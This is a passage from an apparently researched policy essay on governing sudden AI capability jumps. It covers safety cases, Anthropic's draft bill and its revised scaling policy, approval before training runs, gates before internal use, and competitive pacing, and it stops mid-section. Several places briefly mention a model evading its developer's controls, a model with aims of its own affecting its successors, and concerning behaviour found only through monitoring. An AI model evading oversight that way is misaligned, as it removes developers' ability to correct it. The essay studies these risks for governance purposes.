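Safety cases have critics in other industries too. Buhl and colleagues report the complaint that they create false assurance, because an adequate case is very hard to write or review. There is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* also records a worry that the people who write them might assess a model less clearly once their job is to argue that it is safe.

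An experiment on a related kind of judgment suggests how hard reviewing might be. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, their preferences agreed only 53 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. After it, agreement was 68 percent among the preferences that researchers held with strong confidence.

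If each comparison had a right answer and the researchers made independent mistakes, 53 percent agreement would mean each was right about 62 percent of the time, and 68 percent agreement would mean about 80 percent. On that simple model, discussion and setting aside doubtful cases help a lot.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Even on these clearer comparisons, they estimated human agreement at only 77 percent. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference in 60 percent of pairs, which is hard to distinguish from guessing given a margin of error of roughly 10 points. Two other leading models scored near chance.

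Reviewing a finished safety case differs from choosing between research proposals because reviewers can inspect evidence and question the case's authors. One reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion, so a careful review could do better. But a safety case may also be harder to judge, because a company writes it to win permission, whereas the proposals came from a model with nothing at stake. The results are a reason to give reviewers time to argue with one another, though there may be little time after a jump, and not to rely on AI reviewers to make up for the shortage.

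### The burden of proof in Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. A federal judge would have the power to stop the model, according to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026).

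This puts the burden of proof back on the people who suspect danger. In May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards because it could not show that the risk was low. Nine months later, it could not show that the risk was high either, so a government lawyer would presumably have struggled to prove to a judge that the danger was imminent. In the invented example of the new training method, there was an 11 percent chance that the model could coach a bioweapons novice. An affirmative rule would stop the developer in that case, but a court applying the draft's standard probably would not.

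*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill, and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026) considers a test that a court can enforce worth far more than voluntary principles, but expects the draft's effect to depend on details such as the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent". Anthropic defended the draft as a set of sensible policies that it had advocated since June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said it would revise the bill after safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Unless the revision changes what the government has to show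 in court, the government will still bear the burden of proof.

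## Since 2024: requiring safeguards before training begins

Under Anthropic's draft bill, a judge could stop a dangerous model, but the weights would already be on the company's servers. Thieves could copy them, and staff could be using the model for research. Since 2024, researchers have proposed that developers put safeguards in place before a training run starts, and in November 2026 Anthropic held back a run for that reason. However, the developer then has to prepare for a model nobody has tested.

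### What can go wrong before release

Companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists AI research, generating training data, testing other models and maintaining the systems that models run on among these internal uses. Such work can give a model unusual access. A model that did it badly, or with aims of its own, could affect its successors, and a rule that applies only at release would not prevent that.

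METR identified part of this problem in 2023. In its bioweapons example, a developer needs strong protection against theft "before it is safe to build the model", while refusals and monitoring can wait until anyone, including the company's own staff, uses it. But the policy METR sketched relied on testing existing models, so the first model with a dangerous ability might still lack the security it needed. A jump in capability makes this more likely because no slightly weaker model comes first as a warning.

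### Approving a training run

*Certified Safe* sets out a full approval process, based mainly on how the US government certifies new aircraft. A company would first tell a federal agency how much compute it planned to use. If the total exceeded 10^26 operations, more than any model had used when the proposal came out in 2024, a board of agency officials and independent experts would review an application with five parts:

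- the model's design, training data and intended uses;
- a timetable for each stage of training, with the number of operations;
- a forecast of the model's test scores at successive checkpoints;
- the safety measures for the run, including frequent tests;
- the security of the data centers and of anywhere else that would hold the model, its code or staff credentials.

The forecast determines how strong the other protections must be. The company must support the forecast with data and arguments, and the agency would probably reject the application if it could not verify them. The safety measures also need a buffer so they can handle abilities somewhat more advanced than those forecast.

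The agency could certify a data center's security in advance for models up to a certain level, depending on which attackers the center could keep out. The board could demand information, call in outside experts and inspect the company's work. The company could start training only after the agency had verified the forecast and confirmed that the safeguards were in place. Inspections would continue during the run, and a checkpoint outside its forecast range could lead to a pause.

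The compute limit is a weak point if progress jumps. *Certified Safe* notes that Gopher, the best model of 2021, had 280 billion parameters, and that a model with only 7 billion outperformed it by late 2023. Parameter count is not the same as training compute, but a good enough method could produce a dangerous model below a fixed limit. The agency could therefore also review smaller runs with unusual features, such as a new architecture. This exception is sensible, but the agency might learn of the new method only from a company that would rather avoid the review.

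The proposal also concedes that its forecasting methods might miss emergent abilities. It suggests that a first version of the law might require approval only before release, and add approval before training once models become more attractive to thieves. Models that are good at exploiting software already seem attractive enough to justify that addition.

### Getting there in stages

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, online 2025) describes a more gradual route. Companies would first notify the government of any planned training run above a compute threshold. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case, covering the model's expected abilities, its security and the plans for testing it. Eventually a regulator would have to approve the run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological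 experiments.

Security requirements would tighten at the same time. Belfield uses a five-level security scale from the research organization RAND. In 2024, no company met the third level, which would probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The top levels are meant to keep out states, and companies might need help from their own government's intelligence agencies to reach those levels.

Belfield would select training runs for review by how much compute they use, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Compute is also easier to police. Governments could let only compliant companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. Auditors could send a cryptographic challenge to chips chosen at random, and a chip that answered too slowly might be busy with an undeclared run.

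The gradual approach would let officials practice before they have to make expensive decisions. But notification alone doesn't let them stop a run, so if a jump came during the early stages, the government would mostly just know which company to contact. Belfield also assumes that progress will continue to come largely from more compute, and acknowledges that significant algorithmic improvements would weaken the case for the plan. Such an improvement is one of the likelier causes of a jump.

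### Preparing for a forecast that may be wrong

If safeguards must be in place before training, the developer has to choose them using a forecast of the model's capabilities, and a jump is by definition a case where that forecast fails. The developer could choose safeguards that match the forecast, safeguards that match a pessimistic estimate it thinks the model is unlikely to exceed, or safeguards one full level above those that match the forecast.

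The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer forecasts that its next model will reach 10 units of effective compute, the most its current safeguards can handle. It sees a 5 percent chance that the model will exceed 40 units, and uses 40 as its pessimistic bound. Each safeguard level covers a 16-fold range, so one full level above the forecast would protect a model of up to 160 units. Each doubling of the safeguards' capacity takes six weeks, and training waits until the work is done. If the model turns out too strong for the safeguards, its weights are underprotected until the developer catches up at the same pace.

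| Prepared for | Delay before training | Weeks underprotected after a 4x jump | After an 8x jump | After a 32x jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast (10 units) | 0 weeks | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| The pessimistic bound (40 units) | 12 weeks | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| One full level above (160 units) | 24 weeks | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The 4x and 8x jumps are about the size of Claude Mythos Preview's lead over the hacking trend, converted at the two growth rates used earlier.

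If no jump comes, a developer that prepared only for the forecast loses nothing, while one that delayed training to add safeguards for a jump may lose ground to rivals. A 12-week delay would let a rival's effective compute grow by 1.7x to 2.3x, and a 24-week delay by 2.8x to 5.2x. But if the next generation of models will need the extra safeguards anyway, the developer needs to delay for them only once. It can also shorten the delay by starting the security work while researchers are still designing the model.

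An 8x jump requires 18 weeks of safeguard work, regardless of when the developer does it. If the developer prepares for the pessimistic bound, it does 12 of those weeks of work before the model exists instead of afterward. A developer that lacks the safeguards after the jump could also delete the weights, but it would lose the whole training run.

Suppose the only possible surprise is an 8x jump, with a 5 percent chance. Preparing for the pessimistic bound adds 12 weeks of delay in 19 cases out of 20 and prevents 12 weeks of exposure in the other, so it is worthwhile if a week of exposure is more than 19 times as bad as a week of delay. Going up to the full level adds another 12 weeks of delay in the 19 cases and 6 in the other, but prevents only 6 more weeks of exposure. For that extra step to be worthwhile, a week of exposure would have to be more than 39 times as bad as a week of delay.

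For the public, the theft of a model that can coach bioweapons novices could easily be hundreds of times worse than a week's delay. For the company, the gap is smaller, because it bears the whole loss from the delay while most of the harm from a theft falls on other people. A company left to choose will therefore tend to prepare only for the forecast, which is a good reason to have a regulator set the safety margin.

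Another weakness of the pessimistic bound is that the people who set it also made the forecast. OpenAI's o1 arrived about eight months ahead of the trend that forecasters would have used in early 2024. At the same two growth rates, eight months is a jump of 4.3x to 10.7x, so even a bound at four times the forecast would have been too low. The "one full level above" rule does not depend on how confident the forecasters are, and outsiders can check it more easily.

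Real safeguard levels are not evenly spaced, though. If the next level means protecting the weights from state-backed programs, which Karnofsky thought could take years, a rule requiring one full level above would mean a long pause even if a jump was unlikely. It seems more practical to require the full level when a company can build it within months, and otherwise to require safeguards for the pessimistic bound and a halt if the model reaches that bound during training. In the example, a developer that had prepared for 40 units would avoid the exposure if it noticed the model reaching that level in time and stopped the run there.

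### Gates before internal use

A developer can also require a check between the end of training and wide use by its own staff. Anthropic did this for the first time with Mythos Preview, after early signs in training suggested the model would have very strong general abilities. Staff spent 24 hours reviewing its alignment, mainly to make sure it would not damage the company's systems. The model passed, and an early version became available inside Anthropic on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company published its risk assessment.

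The review was too short to find the worst problems. Verma and Tkeshelashvili note in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) that the most concerning behavior emerged only later, during monitored internal use. Anthropic had worried most about long tasks with network access, which are hard to test in a day. Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that developers should rely less on testing before deployment and more on staged access, live monitoring and repeated authorization.

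That advice is especially relevant after a jump. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) takes less reassurance than before from the good behavior of earlier models, because Mythos Preview was further ahead of its predecessor than previous models had been of theirs. The company also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think they posed significant risks with this model, but said the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable ones.

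Anthropic has since held back full internal deployment of another frontier model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying the company limited the model's use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. These limits reduce what the model can do inside the company, but thieves could still steal the weights.

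The law has begun to cover internal use too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) described internal use as apparently ungoverned. California now requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use and submit quarterly summaries. However, a model that arrived just after one summary could be in use for almost three months before the next.

The European Union's rules call for companies to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market. It is less clear whether they apply to a model that a company uses only internally, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out arguments on both sides. If they do not, a company whose model had suddenly become much more capable could keep it off the market and still use it for research. *Certified Safe* lists unapproved internal use among the main challenges for an approval system,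 because a company could hide it.

### The pretraining run that Anthropic delayed

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, which it had decided were not yet good enough for the next generation, according to the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). No incident had prompted the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if safety progress falls short by January.

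This is the clearest known case of a leading company delaying a training run until its safeguards improve. But Anthropic raised the standard itself and will decide when it has met it, so outsiders can rely on this less than on a commitment with a condition fixed in advance. Anthropic cited a higher standard in general and no forecast that the next model would cross a particular threshold.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause was real, suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have used the time and machines for later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if such a public statement were a cover. Outside evaluators, including METR, may be better placed to judge, because Anthropic has given them access to its models similar to an employee's.

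Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the growth rates used earlier, a rival's effective compute would grow 1.3x to 1.5x in six weeks. Investors did not seem alarmed. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though the rise may have had other causes.

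### A government power to block training

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, also proposes that federal law require safeguards at this early stage. Each time companies began training a new frontier model or deploying it internally, they would have to assess the risks, covering alignment, monitoring and security. The government could block internal training and deployment, as well as commercial releases, if they posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for these decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secret. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that states could go further in most areas.

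This goes well beyond the draft bill that Anthropic circulated before October. That draft required the government to show a catastrophe was imminent, and a model nobody has trained yet poses no imminent danger. An "unacceptable" risk could lie further in the future. But the essay gives only an early outline, and the government's power would depend on how Congress wrote the law.

CyberScoop reports that Amodei is open to limits on the compute used for AI research, but prefers blocking the training or deployment of models without matching safeguards, because that rewards companies for making safer technology. Officials can look at test results before a model is deployed, but before it is trained they have only a forecast. It would therefore matter a great deal who bears the burden of proof, and Amodei's wording seems to leave it with the government.

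A law would also have to define when training begins. A company that keeps training the same model for months after pretraining could pass a dangerous threshold without starting a new training run under the law's definition.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports both the assessments and the power to block. Lifland expects contested judgment calls because the science of risk assessment is still so weak, but would rather have the government make them than trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

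### Why six weeks of delay may buy only three days

According to Lifland, the AI Futures Project's model predicts that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The figure is so small largely because Anthropic is delaying one stage of the work while research continues, which lets it make up most of the lost time. When the run begins in January, it can use any better methods researchers have found since November, and some of the machines will probably have done other useful work in the meantime.

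*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a given level of ability are developed. By that measure, the delay postpones such systems by only about 6 percent of its length. But Anthropic said it wanted the time primarily for security and alignment, and a delay can help with those even if it barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. If engineers need five more weeks to move the weights to a better-protected network, a six-week delay means the new model's weights never exist outside it. A year's delay in which nobody worked on security would postpone those capabilities for longer but leave the weights as exposed as they would have been without it.

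Alignment is harder to fit into a fixed delay than security engineering. Six weeks may be enough to fix known faults in a training process, but it is very little time to solve an open research problem. Lifland, who favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. A gain of two or three days is negligible compared with that.

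Research that continues while the training run is delayed also produces the kind of methods that Westover worried thieves would take. Better protection for the weights would not prevent that theft unless it also covered this research.

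## February 2026: Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

Anthropic delayed a training run in November 2026, though none of its own rules required it to. Nine months earlier, it had withdrawn its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models, citing competition as the main reason. This is a problem for every repair described so far, because closer tests, wider margins, safety cases and safeguards before training all make a commitment stricter, and so harder to keep while rivals carry on.

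### Escape clauses before 2026

In 2023, METR had proposed letting a developer keep scaling if its rivals rushed ahead, provided it admitted that this was no longer safe. The developer would still have to test its models rigorously and keep working on protections. METR did not expect voluntary promises to be enough or intend them to replace regulation.

Anthropic's first exception was narrower, but it grew, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI. In 2023, the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version on, Anthropic could consider lowering its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it lowered them, it would have to invest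 significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

On paper, a jump in AI capabilities at one less careful company could already have released Anthropic from its promise. But the clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was binding.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to promote the industry-wide recommendations but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough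 to prepare for.

Little changed for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic keeps its existing ASL-3 safeguards and expects to meet its own recommendation for the industry. The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it plans to do is much wider for models that could automate AI research. It recommends that a developer of such a model make a strong argument that even the most capable states could not misuse or steal it, which would probably require the fourth of RAND's five security levels. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects and to log and analyze all critical development work, but it does not promise to reach the fourth level before it builds such a model.

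Williams and Freund describe this as a change of default. Anthropic's default used to be strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals did not match them. Its default is now weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Part of the replacement is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which Anthropic will grade itself. The goals have dates, which is a drawback if capabilities jump. A general improvement in security, for example, was due in July 2027, although Anthropic thought automated AI research could arrive as early as the start of that year. Under the old policy, a more capable model would have brought the requirement forward, but the roadmap's dates stay the same until someone changes them.

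### The promises that depend on rivals

An appendix to the new policy lists what Anthropic will do in three competitive situations. The February version of the appendix defined a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
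| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

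The table leaves out the case where a close rival has weaker safeguards. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, TheZvi considers this the most likely case and presumes that Anthropic would go ahead if it thought its own safeguards were sufficiently better than the rival's.

The promises to delay also apply only to models that could greatly speed up research. If a model went from failing a biology quiz to helping a novice make bioweapons, Anthropic would still be committed to its ASL-3 safeguards, but the appendix would not require it to delay the model.

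In April, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the appendix does not cover, and called this mostly a clarification. The added sentence makes pausing alone easier to defend inside the company, but outsiders could not show that Anthropic had not followed it.

### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky gives the fullest defense of the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Much of his argument is that Anthropic would have needed a long pause to protect its model weights from state-backed thieves in time. RAND had written that its top security level was "currently not possible".

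With that target, staff could either try long shots that would probably waste effort, or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline stayed far off. Karnofsky thinks the earlier push for ASL-3 safeguards against misuse went better because the goal was ambitious but achievable. He compares this to a runner who gets a faster time when aiming for a personal record than when aiming for a world record.

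That is probably right about motivation. But the danger from a stolen model does not depend on what its developer can achieve, and a target that staff can reach may still leave the weights exposed to the most capable thieves. Karnofsky accepts a version of this, and doubts that either the old or the new policy could keep risk low if it is voluntary.

Karnofsky also says the old rules distorted the company's judgment. In his account, they created pressure to find that models lacked dangerous abilities, and they may have drawn effort away from many smaller security improvements toward a few conspicuous measures, such as limits on how fast data could leave the company's network.

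Karnofsky argues that a lone pause would look like a false alarm and would probably help Anthropic's rivals raise money and hire. He adds that the winning side is usually the one most able to propose a draw, so a company that had fallen behind might have less influence over regulation.

Karnofsky does not rule out a lone pause and has written a private document on when one might be justified, but he has very little confidence that anyone can define those circumstances in advance. Defining them is hard, but a rule fixed beforehand would be most useful during a jump, when a company would have the least time to think and the most money at stake.

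The timing is easier to defend. Karnofsky had pushed for the change since February 2025 and thought that abandoning the promise at the last possible moment would encourage other companies to do the same. A sudden jump in AI capabilities could have brought that moment on within weeks.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. One commenter on his post reports hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy would hold the company to its commitments. Some said that Anthropic was aiming for security against state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it fell short. The commenter, who has an amateur background in computer security, had told them that this level of security was unachievable and that the company would change the standard before having to meet it. The commenter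 says nearly every employee dismissed the objection.

Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, so it may not have broken the written terms. But people relied on what its employees told them, so the commenter has good grounds for calling the change a broken promise. If an outsider could predict that Anthropic would not keep the commitment, the company's rivals and regulators presumably could too, and the promise would have had little influence on them.

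TheZvi thinks the old safety levels were valuable mainly because they forced Anthropic to follow a burdensome rule or admit that it had not. Under the new policy, Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong enough, and TheZvi sees no check that a model must pass before release. TheZvi also worries that without a commitment to pause, the company may not keep the practical ability to do so. The halts that summer suggest that it kept at least some of that ability.

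Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and became more positive on closer study. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and actually paused, and so fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its models. They prefer this third option to a commitment that nobody would follow. But they think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for safety work or board approval before it deploys models above a set level of capability. Neither would have reduced its lead by much.

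They also feared that other companies would weaken their policies without offering anything in return. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a wider retreat. In one of its examples, companies that once broadly prohibited military work now pursue it. That change has little to do with pausing, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic's revision started a trend.

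The broadest criticism came in November. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized a public statement against Anthropic the day before the company's shares began trading. Its signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible. The center cited the dropped pause commitments as one of its grievances. *The MisAnthropic Statement* itself says that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The company did weaken them, but "quietly" is unfair, because it announced the change and Karnofsky defended it at length.

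Twelve days later, Anthropic announced its training delay. It also announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). So the company did slow down on its own after withdrawing its promise to do so. This is some evidence that the revision was not a decision to race regardless of risk. It is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would accept a year-long delay, which was Karnofsky's worry.

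### What rivals allow themselves

OpenAI has an escape clause too. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would still have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

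That last condition should stop two companies from taking turns to undercut each other. But if OpenAI has to be only slightly more careful than its rival, the least careful company in effect sets the minimum for everyone. The clause also depends on a release, so a rival that used a suddenly more capable model only for its own research would not trigger it, even though that might be how the rival advanced most. The clause may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August.

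Google DeepMind was less explicit. In *Frontier Safety Framework 3*, from September 2025, the company wrote that some of its safeguards would effectively reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organizations provided similar protection. That is a reason to relax those safeguards if others do not match them, but the company did not say when it would do so.

### How many delays a lead can pay for

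Suppose a company is ahead of its nearest rival by a time *L*, the rival never pauses, and each new threshold costs the company a delay *d* while it builds safeguards. The lead then lasts for

*L* / *d*

thresholds. A three-month lead is about 13 weeks. With six-week delays, it covers two thresholds and leaves the company a week ahead. A third delay would put it five weeks behind.

The table gives the number of full delays that different leads can cover.

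| Delay at each threshold | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 6 | 13 | 26 |
| 6 weeks | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 months | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 year | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the first column is the realistic one. It fits how companies have behaved so far. They have accepted halts and delays of a few weeks, but Anthropic dropped its promise when it foresaw that safeguards would take far longer than its lead would last.

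Here, *d* is the lead a company loses to rivals, which can be much less than the length of the delay. If research continues and a six-week delay reduces the lead by only three days, as the AI Futures Project estimated for Anthropic's, a three-month lead would last for about 30 such delays. A company can also regain time between thresholds. If it loses six weeks at each threshold but regains two before the next, its net loss is four weeks, and the same lead lasts for three delays instead of two.

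Under the appendix, Anthropic would stop delaying once it no longer believed it had a "significant" lead. The appendix does not define "significant". If the word meant at least a month, Anthropic could use only about nine of the 13 weeks, enough for one full six-week delay.

### What a jump does to the lead

If a model passes three thresholds at once and the company has to build the safeguards one after another, the company needs 18 weeks. With a 13-week lead, it finishes five weeks behind. Gradual progress past the same three thresholds could cause less delay, because staff would have time to prepare that a jump doesn't give them. If they did half the work for each threshold before a model reached it, the delays would add up to nine weeks and the company would still be four weeks ahead.

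The loss would be smaller if different teams could build the safeguards at the same time. In the best case, all three would take only six weeks. But security engineers would probably have to work on more than one, so the actual time would fall between six weeks and the time needed to build them one after another.

A jump can also lengthen the lead, if it comes from a method that only the leader has. Suppose the method puts the company another four months ahead, which is roughly the gap between Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 when Epoch AI compared both with the trend in hacking ability. The lead grows to about 30 weeks, so the company can spend 18 weeks on safeguards and still be 12 ahead. This is the case in which Anthropic's appendix still requires a delay, if the model is "highly capable" and there is clear evidence that no rival is close.

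Getting that evidence may be the hardest part. Karnofsky points out that a company knows little about its rivals' safeguards, or about models they are still training or using only internally. A leader that has just made an unexpected jump has particular reason to wonder whether someone else has found the same method. It could also lose its new lead within days if someone stole the weights or an employee took the method to a competitor. If a rival makes the jump first, the company has no lead left to give up.

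### Restraint by one company and by many

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes "burning a lead", where a developer spends its lead on safety, from dropping out of the race, where it slows down even though it will fall behind. Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. In his terms, Anthropic's old promise could have required it to drop out of the race, while the new appendix calls only for burning a lead.

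One careful company can do either without anyone else's agreement. A company that drops out can also put more of its resources into safety research and share the results. But the companies still racing keep creating the danger, and a lead gives a company extra time only until the others catch up.

Carlsmith argues that this may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side wants to hold back if the other will, than to the prisoner's dilemma people often describe, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, one country faces a 50 percent risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its competitor does, and 10 percent if neither rushes.

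Carlsmith leaves open the value of worlds where humanity survives, so suppose the country assigns a value of 1 to a world it leads, 0.5 to one its competitor leads and 0.75 to one they share. Extinction has a value of 0, and if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The table shows the value the country can expect on average.

| | Competitor rushes | Competitor holds back |
|---|---|---|
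| Country rushes | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Country holds back | 0.20 | 0.68 |

A country does better to rush if its competitor rushes, but to hold back if its competitor holds back, because the extra risk of extinction then outweighs the gain from leading. Holding back stays the better response unless the country thinks a world led by its competitor would be less than about a ninth as good as one it led itself. Announcing that everyone else will race can therefore help make them race, which is a fair worry about Anthropic's revision.

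Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. A competitor that put the risk at 1 percent in every case would expect a payoff of 0.99 from rushing alone and 0.74 if both sides held back, so it would rush. It would gain nothing from an agreement, since it would expect the same 0.74 if both sides rushed. Carlsmith acknowledges that a competitor who doubts the danger may rush regardless and refuse to sign anything. A careful company's promise does little to change that competitor's mind, though evidence of danger might.

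### Conditional promises, laws and treaties

A company that promises only to match its rivals gives up little if they do nothing, but such promises can leave every company waiting for the others. If two companies each promise to adopt a safeguard once the other has, both keep their promises even if neither ever adopts it. For either to adopt it, one has to go first, or an outside body has to get both to commit at the same time.

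Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safety measures only when it has strong evidence about every relevant competitor, which is harder to get when there are more of them. If there were four, and each had an independent 80 percent chance of providing such evidence, the chance of all four providing it would be only 41 percent. After a jump in capabilities, the evidence would probably also be out of date, since it would describe safeguards for weaker models. Conditional promises require little enough to be worth making, but they are unlikely to hold the industry back when a jump comes.

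If a law imposes the same six-week delay at a threshold on every company in a country, none loses ground to domestic rivals, and only their lead over companies outside the law's reach matters. If the nearest of those were nine months behind, companies under the law could take six full delays instead of two without losing their lead. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about such laws because governments routinely help private companies coordinate. He would make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that a model met clear safety standards.

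Williams and Freund argue that if competition prevents Anthropic from pausing alone, then by its own reasoning Anthropic should push harder for regulation. The draft bill it circulated later that year fell well short of that, but Amodei's November proposal came much closer.

The revision might make such a law harder to pass. Karnofsky has found that officials are more willing to require what companies already do, and they may dismiss recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to follow itself. But they might just as well conclude that companies cannot keep the risk low unless the law forces them to. Karnofsky thinks both reactions would be mostly justified.

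Domestic law does not end competition between countries. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues for giving humanity the collective ability to restrict dangerous AI development, including by halting frontier development, if enough political will appears. The Chemical Weapons Convention and International Atomic Energy Agency inspections are precedents for parts of this. But Carlsmith notes that no body governs states the way a national government governs companies, and doubts that creating one would be wise, because it would concentrate so much power.

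Sudden jumps in AI progress are an additional problem for a treaty. Inspectors can look for large collections of chips, but research on better algorithms is much harder to detect or prevent. Carlsmith notes that algorithmic progress also makes any computing power that escapes the agreement more potent. A country might therefore stay within its declared limits and still gain a large advantage from a new method. Other governments that feared this would be reluctant to let their own companies wait.

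## Late 2026: waiting periods and limits on compute

Closer tests, safety cases and safeguards before training all depend on someone judging how dangerous a model is or will be, and that judgment is least reliable when capabilities jump. In the second half of 2026, researchers and company leaders proposed rules that apply whether or not anyone has detected a danger. For example, a company might have to wait before using a new model for research, or use no more than a fixed share of its compute to make models more capable. Lifland (2026) calls this unconditional pacing in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Conditional pacing starts only when a risk assessment or a capability threshold triggers it.

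A test that misses something cannot make an unconditional rule fail. But such a rule slows work on harmless models, and some of the late 2026 proposals still require measurement.

### Waiting before a new model can help build the next

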